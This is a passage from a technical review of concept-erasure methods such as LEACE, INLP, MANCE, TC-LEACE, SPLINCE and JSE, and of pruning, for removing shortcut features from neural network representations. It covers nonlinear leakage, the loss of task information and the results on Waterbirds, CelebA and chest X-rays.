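| small neural network | new people | 0.863–0.903 |

Sampling error could explain the linear result on new people. Each eraser had about 93,000 training images, and for an attribute that half the faces have, the formula above gives an AUROC of 0.55. The neural network's result is far too high to be explained this way. Among faces with the same task label, the stronger probes kept between 91.5% and 97.3% of their advantage over chance when tested on LEACE-erased vectors instead of the originals.

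These networks weren't trained to classify CelebA, and a classifier trained on a biased dataset might store the shortcut differently. But LEACE removes only one of 768 dimensions, so it isn't surprising that a flexible probe can still recover so much information about the shortcut.

### When a nonlinear trace matters

A linear head on top of the edited layer can't compute x₁x₂, so it can't use most of what a nonlinear probe finds. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) prove a version of this for two-class tasks in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. Their theorem covers classifiers that compare a linear score with a threshold and then give one of two fixed probabilities. If no such classifier can predict Z from X, then none can predict Z from the head's output either, because guessing Z from that output amounts to applying another such classifier to X, which by assumption can't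 predict Z.

LEACE doesn't always meet the theorem's assumption, because it equalises means, whereas the theorem is about thresholds. In the earlier example with one outlying photograph, the means are equal, but a two-class head could still separate water from land in 19 of 20 cases. LEACE does guarantee that the head's average score is the same for both backgrounds on the fitting data.

With more than two classes, a linear head can reveal the shortcut even when the representation is guarded in the theorem's sense. Ravfogel and colleagues show this with four clusters, one in each quadrant, like the corners in the example above. If the head has four classes with weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), the highest-scoring class for each photograph identifies its corner, which determines the background. A linear probe cannot recover the background from any of the four scores, but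 choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step.

Their general theorem covers data that a set of planes divides into K regions, where all the examples in a region have the same value of Z. Even if the data are linearly guarded, there is a linear head with K classes whose predictions reveal Z almost perfectly. This corrects an assumption in earlier work, including the INLP paper, that a linear head on guarded vectors can't recover the erased property. The theorem shows only that such a head exists. A head trained on the task may be nothing like it, and a task with only a few classes gives the predictions fewer opportunities to reveal Z. The result is therefore more relevant to the 28 occupations in Bias in Bios than to the two types of bird in Waterbirds.

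Nonlinear traces become more of a problem when the edited layer is followed by nonlinear layers. In the corner example, a layer of four ReLU units can compute

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

This is 2 for water and −2 for land, so after one more layer a linear head can use the background again. A frozen network will do this only if its existing weights already combine the units in this way. However, further training of the later layers on skewed data would push them toward this combination. Applying LEACE at every layer would remove the linear trace each time it reappears, but *LEACE* (Belrose et al.) leaves open whether a network trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the property in completely nonlinear ways.

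The risk is greatest when someone shares the representation, because the recipient can train any classifier on it. Hospitals increasingly share representations of medical images instead of the images themselves, which is the situation He and colleagues have in mind. A guarantee against linear probes offers little protection in that case.

How robust the remaining information is also matters. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines networks further trained to suppress a feature. After suppression, linear probes for the feature were near chance, but gradient-boosted trees, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, still had an AUROC of about 0.72, down from 0.93. Adding random noise equal to 10% of the activations' original typical size reduced the trees' AUROC to about 0.50, whereas the same noise before suppression had left it at 0.915. The test was exploratory and involved neither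 erasure nor pruning, but it suggests that a probe can sometimes recover a feature from differences so small that modest noise hides them. It would be useful to repeat the noise test after LEACE, where the nonlinear trace may be much stronger.

### Erasing with kernels

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) found that a nonlinear classifier could predict gender from GloVe and BERT representations with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure. They tried to remove these nonlinear traces by applying the linear method to a longer list of features computed from X. A kernel is a function κ(x, y) that measures the similarity of two vectors and equals the dot product Φ(x) · Φ(y) of their feature lists. For a representation with two units, the kernel (γ x · y + α)² corresponds to six features: a constant, the two units, their squares and their product. In the corner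 example, the product is the background, so removing that direction in feature space would erase the background.

The method runs the RLACE game between predictor and projection on Φ(x) instead of x. Computing this exactly takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so Ravfogel and colleagues approximate Φ with a short list of features. After the projection edits this list, the rest of the network can't use it, because its input must be a vector like x. They therefore train a small neural network to turn each x into a new vector whose features are close to the edited ones.

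Kernel erasure protected gender against a classifier with the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover it. As with LEACE, equalising the means of one list of features doesn't equalise the means of every other list. Iskander and colleagues add that protection can fail even against the same kernel with different parameters. In their GloVe test, the RBF classifier was still 96.2% accurate after kernel erasure, slightly more than after INLP or RLACE.

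### Erasing with gradients

Iskander and colleagues avoid choosing a kernel by training a neural network as the probe. Their method is iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP). The probe gives each representation a score f(x), which is positive for one value of Z and negative for the other. IGBP moves x towards the boundary, where the score is zero and the probe can't tell which value is more likely:

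x′ = x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. For a linear probe without a threshold, the formula is the projection that INLP uses. Moving along the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss would work badly, because that gradient is almost zero for examples the probe classifies confidently, and those examples need the largest change. IGBP instead uses a loss that grows with the square of the score.

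For a nonlinear probe, one step usually doesn't reach the boundary exactly. In the corner example, suppose the probe is f(x) = x₁x₂. At (1, 1), the score is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1), so the step leads to (0.5, 0.5), where the score is still 0.25. The land photograph at (1, −1) moves to (0.5, −0.5), where the score is −0.25. A new probe could still separate the two perfectly. IGBP therefore trains a new probe on the edited vectors and repeats the step, using measures such as accuracy or fairness to decide when to stop.

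On GloVe, IGBP reduced the RBF classifier's accuracy to 69.9%, much lower than the other methods did. This is a meaningful test because IGBP's own probe was a different type of classifier, a network with one hidden layer. But 69.9% is well above chance, and the linear classifier scored 56.6%.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, add a limit on where the edit can move a representation. They assume that representations of natural inputs lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than X, and that moving away from this surface damages other information. In each round, MANCE does the following for every representation:

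1. It finds the nearest unedited representations and uses PCA to estimate the directions in which they vary.
2. It takes the gradient of a neural probe for Z and keeps only the part that lies along those directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation.
3. It subtracts some of the representation's component along the resulting direction. The size of the step can't exceed a fixed fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.

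A new probe replaces the old one every eight rounds. A variant called MANCE++ first applies LEACE and then removes the two additional directions in which the covariance matrices for the two values of Z differ most. This extra step targets the kind of difference in the corner example, where the two units covary positively for water and negatively for land.

Avitan and colleagues tested these methods on 13 language models, trying to erase three properties: gender in Bias in Bios, the safety of a response, and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. They also measured how well a probe could predict a control property that each edit should preserve, such as the person's occupation. The table shows the results when an edit could lower accuracy on the control property by at most three percentage points. Leakage is the accuracy of a new neural probe minus the accuracy of always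 guessing the most common value, averaged over the settings within that limit.

| Method | Leakage (points) | Settings within the limit (of 39) | Settings at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 39 | 5 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 39 | 7 |
| IGBP | 9.4 | 38 | 4 |
| LEACE plus two covariance directions | 8.9 | 38 | 16 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 39 | 13 |
| MANCE | 2.0 | 39 | 20 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 37 | 32 |

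Removing two more directions after LEACE halved the leakage, so a simple difference in covariance must account for much of what a neural probe finds. Following the gradient without staying near the surface left 9.8 points of leakage and stayed within the limit in only 30 settings, which supports MANCE's approach of staying near the surface. MANCE is slower than the linear methods, taking about eight minutes for gender compared with a few seconds for LEACE.

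The zero leakage reported for MANCE++ is probably too optimistic. Leakage was measured with a small neural network, the same type of classifier that MANCE trains against. Kernel erasure also looked successful when tested with the same kernel it used for erasure. Avitan and colleagues also seem to have trained the probe on the same examples as the eraser, which can hide information that a probe trained on fresh examples would find. For iterative methods, they report the round with the least leakage. They used the validation data only to decide when to stop training the probes, so they must have chosen that round on the test data. This favours methods with many rounds over LEACE, which has one.

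### How strong a probe has to be

Avitan and colleagues also erased each of CelebA's 40 attributes from CLIP representations, and LEACE left only 4 to 7 points of leakage. This result isn't directly comparable with He and colleagues' AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90, because leakage has a ceiling that AUROC doesn't. If only 5% of faces have an attribute, always guessing that it is absent is 95% accurate, so even a perfect probe can show no more than five points of leakage. He and colleagues also trained their probes on about 23,000 images, compared with 1,200 in the *MANCE* experiment, so their study gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could recover.

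A probe can also fail because it isn't suited to the data. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), which introduces the Obliviator method in the table, reports that neural probes were at chance after an early version of the erasure, while an RBF classifier was about 80% accurate. The neural probes reached a similar accuracy when the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, which made the remaining information easier to find. A result at chance is therefore much more convincing when several types of probe agree.

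If the edit is an invertible function, an attacker could in principle undo it and recover everything. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) criticises some earlier nonlinear methods because they learn functions that are still invertible in principle, even though training makes them nearly impossible to invert. The paper calls nonlinear erasure largely an open problem. A projection, by contrast, destroys the information along the direction it removes, although other directions may still carry Z.

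A perfect nonlinear eraser would make the edited vector statistically independent of Z. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) studies what would follow if a method achieved this. Its encoder produces the erased vector, and its decoder combines that vector with a chosen value of Z to produce a representation. If the erased vector is independent of Z and the decoder can reconstruct every original representation exactly, then, under a mild technical condition, decoding the erased vector of a bird on land with Z set to "water" gives exactly the representation that the same bird would have had on water. With real data, independence and exact reconstruction can hold only approximately.

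Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no efficient method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. A representation could, for example, contain Z in an encrypted form that no practical probe could read and no eraser could locate. Trained networks are unlikely to encrypt a background, but because hidden information is possible in principle, passing any number of probe tests would not prove that Z is gone.

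### Nonlinear probes after pruning

A search found no experiments that train a nonlinear probe for the shortcut after deleting units. However, a neural probe with enough data can do at least as well as a linear one, so it should be able to read the shortcut whenever a linear probe still can after pruning.

It is less clear whether pruning leaves more for a nonlinear probe to recover than LEACE does. LEACE removes a single dimension for a binary shortcut, so nearly all of the nonlinear information remains. Darbinyan and colleagues' pruned ResNet-50 kept only 100 of its 2,048 units, so it may well have lost more of the nonlinear information about the background, though a linear probe could probably still find some information about it. Consistent with this, INLP removes more dimensions than LEACE and left less for the neural probe to recover in Avitan and colleagues' test. Deleting one to three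 channels, as You and colleagues did, would probably make little difference to either kind of probe. A direct test would train the same neural probe after LEACE, after pruning, and after deleting an equal number of random units, using new images each time.

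## How much task information does each method destroy?

Removing a shortcut can also remove information that the classifier needs for its task, for two main reasons. A method may delete more dimensions than it needs to, or it may delete the wrong direction because the shortcut label (Z) and the task label (Y) are correlated in the data used for fitting. We have to look at accuracy group by group to detect this loss, because average accuracy may also fall when the classifier can no longer use the shortcut.

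### Removing too many dimensions

The part-of-speech test in *LEACE* shows how much the number of dimensions removed can matter. Belrose and colleagues edited one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well the model still predicted words. LEACE removed 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and INLP removed 360. If the removed directions were random, an unrelated feature's direction would keep on average 98% of its squared length after LEACE and 53% after INLP.

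The two methods also lead to different conclusions about which BERT layer is damaged most. With LEACE, the damage was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. With INLP, it was greatest at layer 6. Belrose and colleagues argue that INLP removes too many dimensions to attribute its effect to part of speech. Their control deleted 18 random dimensions, which is a fair comparison for LEACE but not for INLP.

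The amnesic probing experiments included a control that removed the same number of dimensions as INLP. It did far less harm, so the number of dimensions alone explains only a small part of the loss. The rest must come from losing part-of-speech information and whatever else lay along the directions INLP removed.

### Why a probe uses task features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that a probe for the shortcut can rely on task features even when the shortcut features are sufficient. Their theorem assumes that some units carry only the task and others only the shortcut, and that the shortcut units alone predict Z perfectly. It also assumes that the probe is a max-margin classifier, such as an SVM. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if trained long enough on separable data.

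Suppose the probe uses only the shortcut units, and the task units also predict Z among the examples nearest its boundary. Giving the task units a small weight then moves all of these examples further from the boundary. The other examples are already far enough away that this small change doesn't make them the nearest, so the margin grows. In this case, the max-margin probe always gives the task units some weight, although this doesn't improve its accuracy.

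For example, suppose unit 1 encodes the bird and unit 2 the background, and the background is more prominent in the two rare combinations:

| Photograph | Original | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| waterbird on water | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| landbird on land | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| landbird on water | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| waterbird on land | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A probe that uses only unit 2 identifies every background with a margin of 1. The max-margin probe instead weights both units equally, which raises the margin to 1.41, so INLP removes the direction (1, 1). Before this edit, a head that used only unit 1 classified every bird correctly and ignored the background. Afterwards, it can't classify either of the common combinations of bird and background, and its score for a waterbird depends on the background. A second round of INLP would set both units to zero.

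Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds can't undo this mixing. They also prove that the representation keeps shrinking as INLP continues and can eventually lose all its information. That second result matters less in practice because INLP is supposed to stop once a probe can no longer predict Z.

Kumar and colleagues tested classifiers that should not rely on the shortcut at all, because Z had the same value in every training example. An ideal removal method would leave such a classifier unchanged. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the shortcut. Two others used tweets, with the author's gender or race as the shortcut, and the fourth used synthetic text. The researchers fitted INLP on data in which Y and Z agreed in between 50% and 99% of examples, and kept the head frozen.

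After 20 rounds, the contradiction classifier was no better than guessing at every level of agreement except 50%, where the labels are uncorrelated. The two tweet classifiers fell below 60% under the same conditions. Since every run had the same number of rounds, the extra damage must come from the correlation. On the synthetic text, accuracy eventually reached 50% even with uncorrelated labels, but it fell faster with stronger correlation.

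Stopping INLP early can leave a classifier more reliant on the shortcut than it was before. Kumar and colleagues measured this reliance on the synthetic text by adding or removing the shortcut, sentence length, and recording how much the prediction changed. When the shortcut agreed with the task label in 80% of examples, task accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds of INLP. By then, changing the sentence length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP. A drop in accuracy after INLP is therefore weak evidence that the original classifier used the shortcut.

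### The three-unit example with correlated labels

LEACE avoids the repeated rounds, but correlated labels still cause it problems. In the three-unit example from the previous section, with x₁ = Y + noise, x₂ = Y + Z + noise and x₃ = Z + noise, Y and Z were independent. Suppose instead that their correlation is 0.8, which means they agree in 90% of photographs. The units' covariances with Z then change from (0, 1, 1) to (0.8, 1.8, 1.0). Even x₁, which responds only to the bird, now fails the test for linear guardedness, because knowing the bird helps to predict the background. Pruning could guard Z only by deleting all three units.

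Any linear score computed from these units has the form aY + bZ plus noise. Its covariance with Z is 0.8a + b, and linear guardedness requires this to be zero, so b = −0.8a. Every guarded score is therefore a multiple of

Y − 0.8Z + noise

The background still affects the score, but it now counts against the bird that usually appears with it. The signal has size 1.8 when Y and Z disagree but only 0.2 when they agree, so the majority groups become the hard ones to classify.

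The table shows the results of refitting a least-squares head on the skewed data after each edit. The second column gives the score's signal, scaled so that the coefficient of Y is 1.

| Edit | Signal in the task score | Accuracy, Y = Z | Accuracy, Y ≠ Z | Z linearly guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Y + 0.67Z | 99% | 68% | no |
| delete x₃ | Y + 0.57Z | 99% | 73% | no |
| delete x₂ | Y + 0.59Z | 91% | 64% | no |
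| delete x₂ and x₃ | Y | 84% | 84% | no |
| LEACE on the skewed data | Y − 0.8Z | 56% | 92% | yes |
| LEACE on group-balanced data | Y | 89% | 89% | no |

LEACE on the skewed data gives the lowest majority-group accuracy in the table. Refitting the head does not cause this, because the frozen original head gives the same predictions. No other guarded score with a threshold of zero can be more accurate on those groups, since the refitted head already minimises the noise.

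Deleting x₂ and x₃ leaves a classifier that doesn't use the background, although a probe can still predict Z from x₁ with 77% accuracy. The probe works only because x₁ encodes the type of bird, which is correlated with the background. Among birds of the same type, x₁ contains no information about the background. This is the better outcome for repairing a classifier, even though the representation fails the guardedness test.

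Fitting LEACE on data with all four groups the same size gives the best result. The covariances with Z are then (0, 1, 1) again, so LEACE removes only the direction in which the background changes the units. Only the bird and noise remain, so we can refit the head on the original skewed photographs without bringing the background back.

The coefficient of −0.8 is −β, where β measures the strength of the association. Here, β is the share of waterbirds among photographs with water minus their share among photographs with land. In the Waterbirds training set, β is 1,057/1,241 − 56/3,554 = 0.84, slightly higher than in the example. In CelebA, β is the share of men with blond hair minus the share of women with blond hair, which is only −0.22. Global erasure should therefore do much less damage on CelebA, if the features combine in roughly this way.

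Holstege and colleagues observed the predicted reversal on real images. After INLP, RLACE or LEACE, their Waterbirds classifiers did much worse on the common combinations, such as landbirds on land, than on the rare ones. They also mapped which parts of an image supported each prediction. In one case after INLP, the water behind a waterbird contributed to the prediction "landbird", as a negative coefficient on Z would cause it to.

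### Guardedness overall and within each class

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. We can split the covariance between any linear score s and the shortcut into two parts:

Cov(s, Z) = E[Cov(s, Z | Y)] + Cov(E[s | Y], E[Z | Y])

The first part measures how much the score varies with the background among birds of the same type. The second part exists because waterbirds usually appear on water. It is nonzero whenever Y and Z are correlated and the average score differs between the two types of bird, as it must for the score to be linearly useful for the task.

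Linear guardedness over the whole dataset requires the two parts to sum to zero, so the first part can't be zero. For the score Y − 0.8Z, the parts are −0.288 and 0.288. When the labels are correlated, an eraser that achieves guardedness overall and keeps a useful linear task signal must therefore leave some leakage within at least one class.

A similar result holds for nonlinear erasure. If the edited vector is completely independent of Z and still carries information about Y, it must depend on Z among examples with the same task label. A stronger eraser therefore can't avoid the conflict if it has to hide Z across the whole dataset.

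He and colleagues also derive a formula for the cost. Let Δ be the distance between the average scores of waterbirds and landbirds on the same background, measured in standard deviations. They express the cost as a change in the AUROC for telling waterbirds from landbirds. If the scores are normally distributed and Δ is the same for both backgrounds, a guarded score has these AUROCs:

- waterbirds on water against landbirds on land: Φ((1 − β)Δ / √2)
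- waterbirds on land against landbirds on water: Φ((1 + β)Δ / √2)

Without the shift that guardedness requires, both comparisons would equal Φ(Δ / √2). For Δ = 2 and β = 0.8, the shift lowers the common comparison from 0.92 to 0.61 and raises the rare one from 0.92 to 0.99.

The formula uses only measurements made before erasure to predict how much LEACE will reduce the task AUROC for comparisons between faces with different values of Z. On 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, its predictions were off by about 0.003 on average. The losses were small, at 0.011 to 0.014, because most pairs were weakly associated. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, where |β| averaged 0.23, the loss was 0.031 to 0.039.

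### Erasing within each task class

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which aims for guardedness within each task class. Let c₀ be the vector of covariances between the units and Z among landbirds, and let c₁ be the same vector among waterbirds. TC-LEACE whitens the representation with a matrix S, removes the component in the span of Sc₀ and Sc₁, and then reverses the whitening. This removes at most two dimensions and changes the representation less than any other linear edit that makes both covariances zero. Fitting TC-LEACE requires both labels, but it can then be applied to new images without them.

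In the three-unit example, both c₀ and c₁ point along (0, 1, 1). TC-LEACE therefore removes the same direction as LEACE fitted on balanced data, and accuracy after refitting is again 89% in every group. Z remains predictable only to the extent that the bird predicts it:

Cov(X′, Z) = β′ Cov(X′, Y)

where X′ is the edited representation and β′ is the share of photographs with water among waterbirds minus that share among landbirds.

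LEACE and TC-LEACE can differ when the background affects the two types of bird differently. On balanced data, LEACE removes only the average of the two effects. The remaining effects point in opposite directions in the two classes, so a probe trained only on waterbirds may still detect the background. TC-LEACE removes both effects but erases an extra dimension.

Both approaches need enough examples in the rarest group. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land. If He and colleagues' error estimate is applied within the waterbird class, the estimated effect of the background in a 2,048-unit representation would have a random error about 6 standard deviations long. Unless the true effect is much larger, the estimated direction would be mostly noise. Reducing the representation to 300 principal components first would cut the error to about 2.4 standard deviations. Repeating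 the rare images equalises the group sizes but doesn't reduce this error.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He et al. tested TC-LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so classifiers can use the tube as a shortcut. Tubes and pneumothorax were strongly associated (β = 0.77), and 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube also showed a pneumothorax.

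The representations came from RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays. He and colleagues fitted the erasers on some patients and tested new task classifiers on others. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Test | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| linear classifier, pneumothorax without a tube against neither | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
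| linear classifier, pneumothorax with a tube against neither | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Most of the damage from LEACE was in patients who had both a pneumothorax and a tube. The tube made the pneumothorax easier to detect before erasure and harder to detect afterwards, as the theory predicts. Some of the original AUROC of 0.907 came from the shortcut, so not all of the fall represents lost information about the disease. But LEACE also lowered the AUROC from 0.886 to 0.808 on comparisons in which no image had a tube, where the shortcut can't explain the drop.

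TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear loss and left the tube about as easy to detect within each diagnosis as LEACE did. Task results were similar in two other pretrained networks. In those networks, TC-LEACE left slightly more conditional leakage than LEACE, but the difference was within the margin the researchers set in advance.

The small neural network lost only 0.021 under LEACE, so most of the task information was still in the representation, but a linear classifier could no longer use it. The network probably recovered tube status from nonlinear traces and corrected for it. Its pneumothorax score still ranked patients by tube status with an AUROC of 0.880, compared with 0.569 for the linear classifier. Linear erasure therefore reduces a nonlinear classifier's performance less, but also does less to stop it using the shortcut.

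The evidence for TC-LEACE's advantage is limited. The pneumothorax result covers a single pair of labels, and only about 100 of the images available for fitting each eraser showed a tube but no pneumothorax. On CelebA, TC-LEACE helped mainly when the labels were strongly associated. For the most weakly associated pairs it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two dimensions instead of one. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement in task AUROC was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

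### Keeping the covariance with the task

SPLINCE, from Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, keeps guardedness over the whole dataset but tries to protect the task. Let C be the covariances between the units and Z, and D the covariances between the units and Y. SPLINCE finds the smallest linear edit P that satisfies

PC = 0 and PD = D

The first condition removes all linear information about the shortcut, as in LEACE. The second leaves every unit's covariance with the task label unchanged. An edit can meet both conditions as long as the column spaces of C and D share only the zero vector. For two binary labels, this means C and D must not be parallel.

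In the three-unit example, D = (1, 1.8, 0.8) and C = (0.8, 1.8, 1.0), so SPLINCE can satisfy both conditions. But its output is linearly guarded, so each unit must still be a multiple of Y − 0.8Z plus noise. The covariance of Y − 0.8Z with Y is only 0.36, so x₁ needs a larger multiple to keep its original covariance of 1 with Y. SPLINCE therefore changes x₁ from Y plus noise to 2.78Y − 2.22Z plus noise. This preserves the covariance with the task, but the majority groups are as hard to classify as after LEACE.

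This is an instance of the theorem, mentioned earlier, that erasers with the same kernel predict identically after an unregularised refit. The proof is short. Let P and Q be two projections with the same kernel. For any x, the difference between x and Qx lies in that kernel, so P removes it too:

Px = PQx

Similarly, Qx = QPx. Each set of edited vectors is therefore a linear function of the other, with no information lost in either direction. A head with weights a on Px gives the same score as a head with weights Pᵀa on Qx, because

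a · Px = a · PQx = (Pᵀa) · Qx

SPLINCE has the same kernel as LEACE, so the two edits allow exactly the same linear predictions, and a linear classifier refitted without regularisation performs the same after either. He and colleagues found that this nearly holds even with mild regularisation. On the chest X-rays, the AUROCs of linear classifiers retrained after LEACE and SPLINCE differed by at most 0.003 on new patients.

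The theorem also requires the loss to have a unique minimum, and this condition can fail in practice. If a head can classify every training image correctly, the unregularised logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. The result can then depend on the optimiser and stopping time.

SPLINCE can make a difference when the head is frozen or regularised. LEACE can make task signals very small, and a penalty on large weights limits the head's use of small signals. In the example, LEACE reduces the covariance of x₁ with Y from 1 to 0.23, whereas SPLINCE keeps it at 1. The tests of SPLINCE on biased text therefore use settings where the theorem doesn't apply.

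The theorem doesn't cover pruning because pruning's kernel is spanned by coordinate axes. Deleting x₂ and x₃ removes every vector of the form (0, a, b), which doesn't include C = (0.8, 1.8, 1.0). Deleting different units gives different kernels, so the choice of units still matters after refitting. The theorem doesn't cover INLP either, since INLP usually removes more directions than the columns of C span.

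### Estimating the task and shortcut together

Joint subspace estimation (JSE), the method of Holstege and colleagues, gives up linear guardedness in order to keep more of the task. It looks for two sets of directions, one for the shortcut and one for the task, and requires them to be perpendicular. It proceeds as follows:

1. It fits two logistic regressions at once, one for Z and one for Y, with perpendicular weight vectors.
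2. It temporarily projects out the task direction and fits both regressions again. It repeats this until it finds no further task direction, so that the latest shortcut direction contains as little of the task as possible.
3. It permanently projects out that shortcut direction, restores the task directions, and starts again from step 1.

JSE removes a direction only if it predicts the shortcut label Z better than a constant guess does and better than it predicts the task label Y. INLP applies only the first test, so when Z and Y are strongly correlated, it can keep removing directions that mainly encode the task. JSE stops when a direction fails either test. A new head is then trained on the remaining representation.

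Holstege and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 20 units, in which one unit determined the shortcut and another determined the task. When these two units had a correlation of 0.8, JSE removed a single direction close to the shortcut unit, while INLP removed mixtures of the two until the task information was gone.

LEACE also lost part of the task unit, and a regression could still recover some of the shortcut unit from its output even though the shortcut label was guarded. This follows from the calculation for the three-unit example. If the correlation is ρ, the guarded combination of the two units is the task unit minus ρ times the shortcut unit, which has no covariance with the shortcut in the skewed data. Holstege and colleagues ran the regression on test data without the correlation, where this combination does covary with the shortcut.

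They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' test of a clean classifier, using a BERT model trained to detect contradictions. The shortcut was a pair of exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence, and BERT had seen only sentences without them. JSE caused no loss of accuracy compared with the clean model, while INLP, RLACE and LEACE all caused losses that grew as the correlation increased.

JSE relies on the task and shortcut directions being perpendicular, or at least on perpendicular directions capturing most of each. In the three-unit example, changing the bird moves the representation along (1, 1, 0) and changing the background moves it along (0, 1, 1). These directions are 60° apart, so no perpendicular pair can match both. JSE may therefore remove some of the task information or leave some of the shortcut. Holstege and colleagues suspect that BERT's representations of the task and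 shortcut overlap in this way after fine-tuning.

### What pruning takes with it

Pruning loses task information mainly because some units are polysemantic. If a unit responds to both bird and background, deleting it removes some information about the bird, while keeping it preserves part of the shortcut. In the three-unit example, deleting x₂ and x₃ gives lower accuracy than erasure fitted on balanced data, because it also removes the difference between them, which is a second, noisier signal of the bird.

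How much this costs depends on how widely the task information is spread. If the units have independent noise, the squared distance between the two classes, measured in standard deviations, is

Δ² = Σ dᵢ² / σᵢ²

where dᵢ is the difference between the class means in unit i and σᵢ is its noise. Deleting a unit removes its term. If all 2,048 units of a ResNet-50 contributed equally, deleting 500 would reduce Δ² by 24% but Δ by only 13%. If those 500 units contained most of the task information, the loss would be much larger. Redundancy of this kind may be why Darbinyan and colleagues could delete all but 100 of the units in a ResNet-50 and still improve its worst-group accuracy.

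Correlated labels can also cause a pruning method to delete units that are useful for the task. Ranking the three units by their correlation with Z in the skewed data puts x₂ first (0.84), followed by x₃ (0.71) and x₁ (0.57), even though x₂ is equally useful for recognising the bird and the background. Deleting x₂ alone lowers accuracy in all four groups, as the table shows. Deleting every unit with a correlation above 0.5 would remove all three.

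Measuring the correlations separately within each class largely fixes the ranking. They become 0 for x₁ and 0.51 for both x₂ and x₃, so the pure task unit is safe. The mixed unit and the pure background unit still tie, and we would need to compare their correlations with Y to separate them. Scores based on image masks also avoid the problem of correlated labels, because they depend on where a unit's evidence lies in the image rather than on which labels occur together.

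Kumar and colleagues' clean-classifier test would work for pruning too. One could train a classifier on birds with a single background, prune the units that a method links to the background, and measure the fall in accuracy with the head frozen. Any fall would be damage to task features, since the background could not have helped the original classifier tell the birds apart. Comparing several pruning rules at the same number of deleted units would show which rule does the least damage.

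### Losing accuracy without losing task information

Accuracy can fall even when removal leaves all task information intact. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, study linear regression with fewer training examples than features. In their setting, the core features determine both the target Y and the shortcut Z exactly, so Z adds no information. They compare models with and without Z as an input.

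With so few examples, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and training selects the one with the smallest total squared weight. Suppose the true target is Y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the shortcut is Z = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are now two core features. The only training example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so Y = 2 and Z = 1. Without Z, the smallest solution is 2x₁, which gives x₂ no weight. With Z, it is x₁ + Z, which equals 2x₁ + x₂. Z therefore lets the model capture part of x₂'s effect on Y even though x₂ never varied in training, and removing Z makes predictions worse whenever x₂ isn't zero.

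The shortcut can also be misleading. If it were Z = x₁ − x₂, the same procedure would give 2x₁ − x₂, and removing Z would help. The effect of removing Z depends on how similarly the shortcut and the target vary along the directions missing from the training data.

Balancing the data doesn't settle this. Let X be the matrix of training examples, with one example per row, and let z and y be the columns of shortcut values and targets. The weight that the model gives to the shortcut is

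w = zᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y / (1 + zᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹z)

Even when zᵀy is zero in balanced data, w can be nonzero because the matrix in the middle gives some examples more influence than others. Take four training examples, one for each combination of Y = ±1 and Z = ±1, whose feature vectors are perpendicular. If the vectors have length 1 when Y and Z agree and length 2 when they disagree, then w = 1.5/3.5 = 0.43. Now add a fifth feature that is always zero in training but contributes with weight 1 to both the target and the shortcut. Its effective weight is 0.43 in a model with Z and 0 in a model without Z. The true weight is 1, so removing the shortcut increases the error on test examples in which the fifth feature varies. Khani and Liang prove that this can happen even if Y and Z are independent in both the training and the test data.

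Their experiments used neural networks and unbalanced data, so they illustrate the wider effect of removal but don't test the result for balanced data. On CelebA, a small network learned from 1,000 labelled images whether a person was wearing lipstick. Some versions also received a label for earrings. The photographs were the same in both cases, so taking away the label couldn't damage the information in them. The accuracies, averaged over 50 runs, were:

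| Group | Share | With the earrings label | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| no lipstick or earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| all | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Average accuracy fell by one percentage point, but worst-group accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1%, so whether the removal hurt depends on the measure. Removing one shortcut can also increase reliance on another. When Khani and Liang removed a label for hair colour but kept the one for earrings, accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

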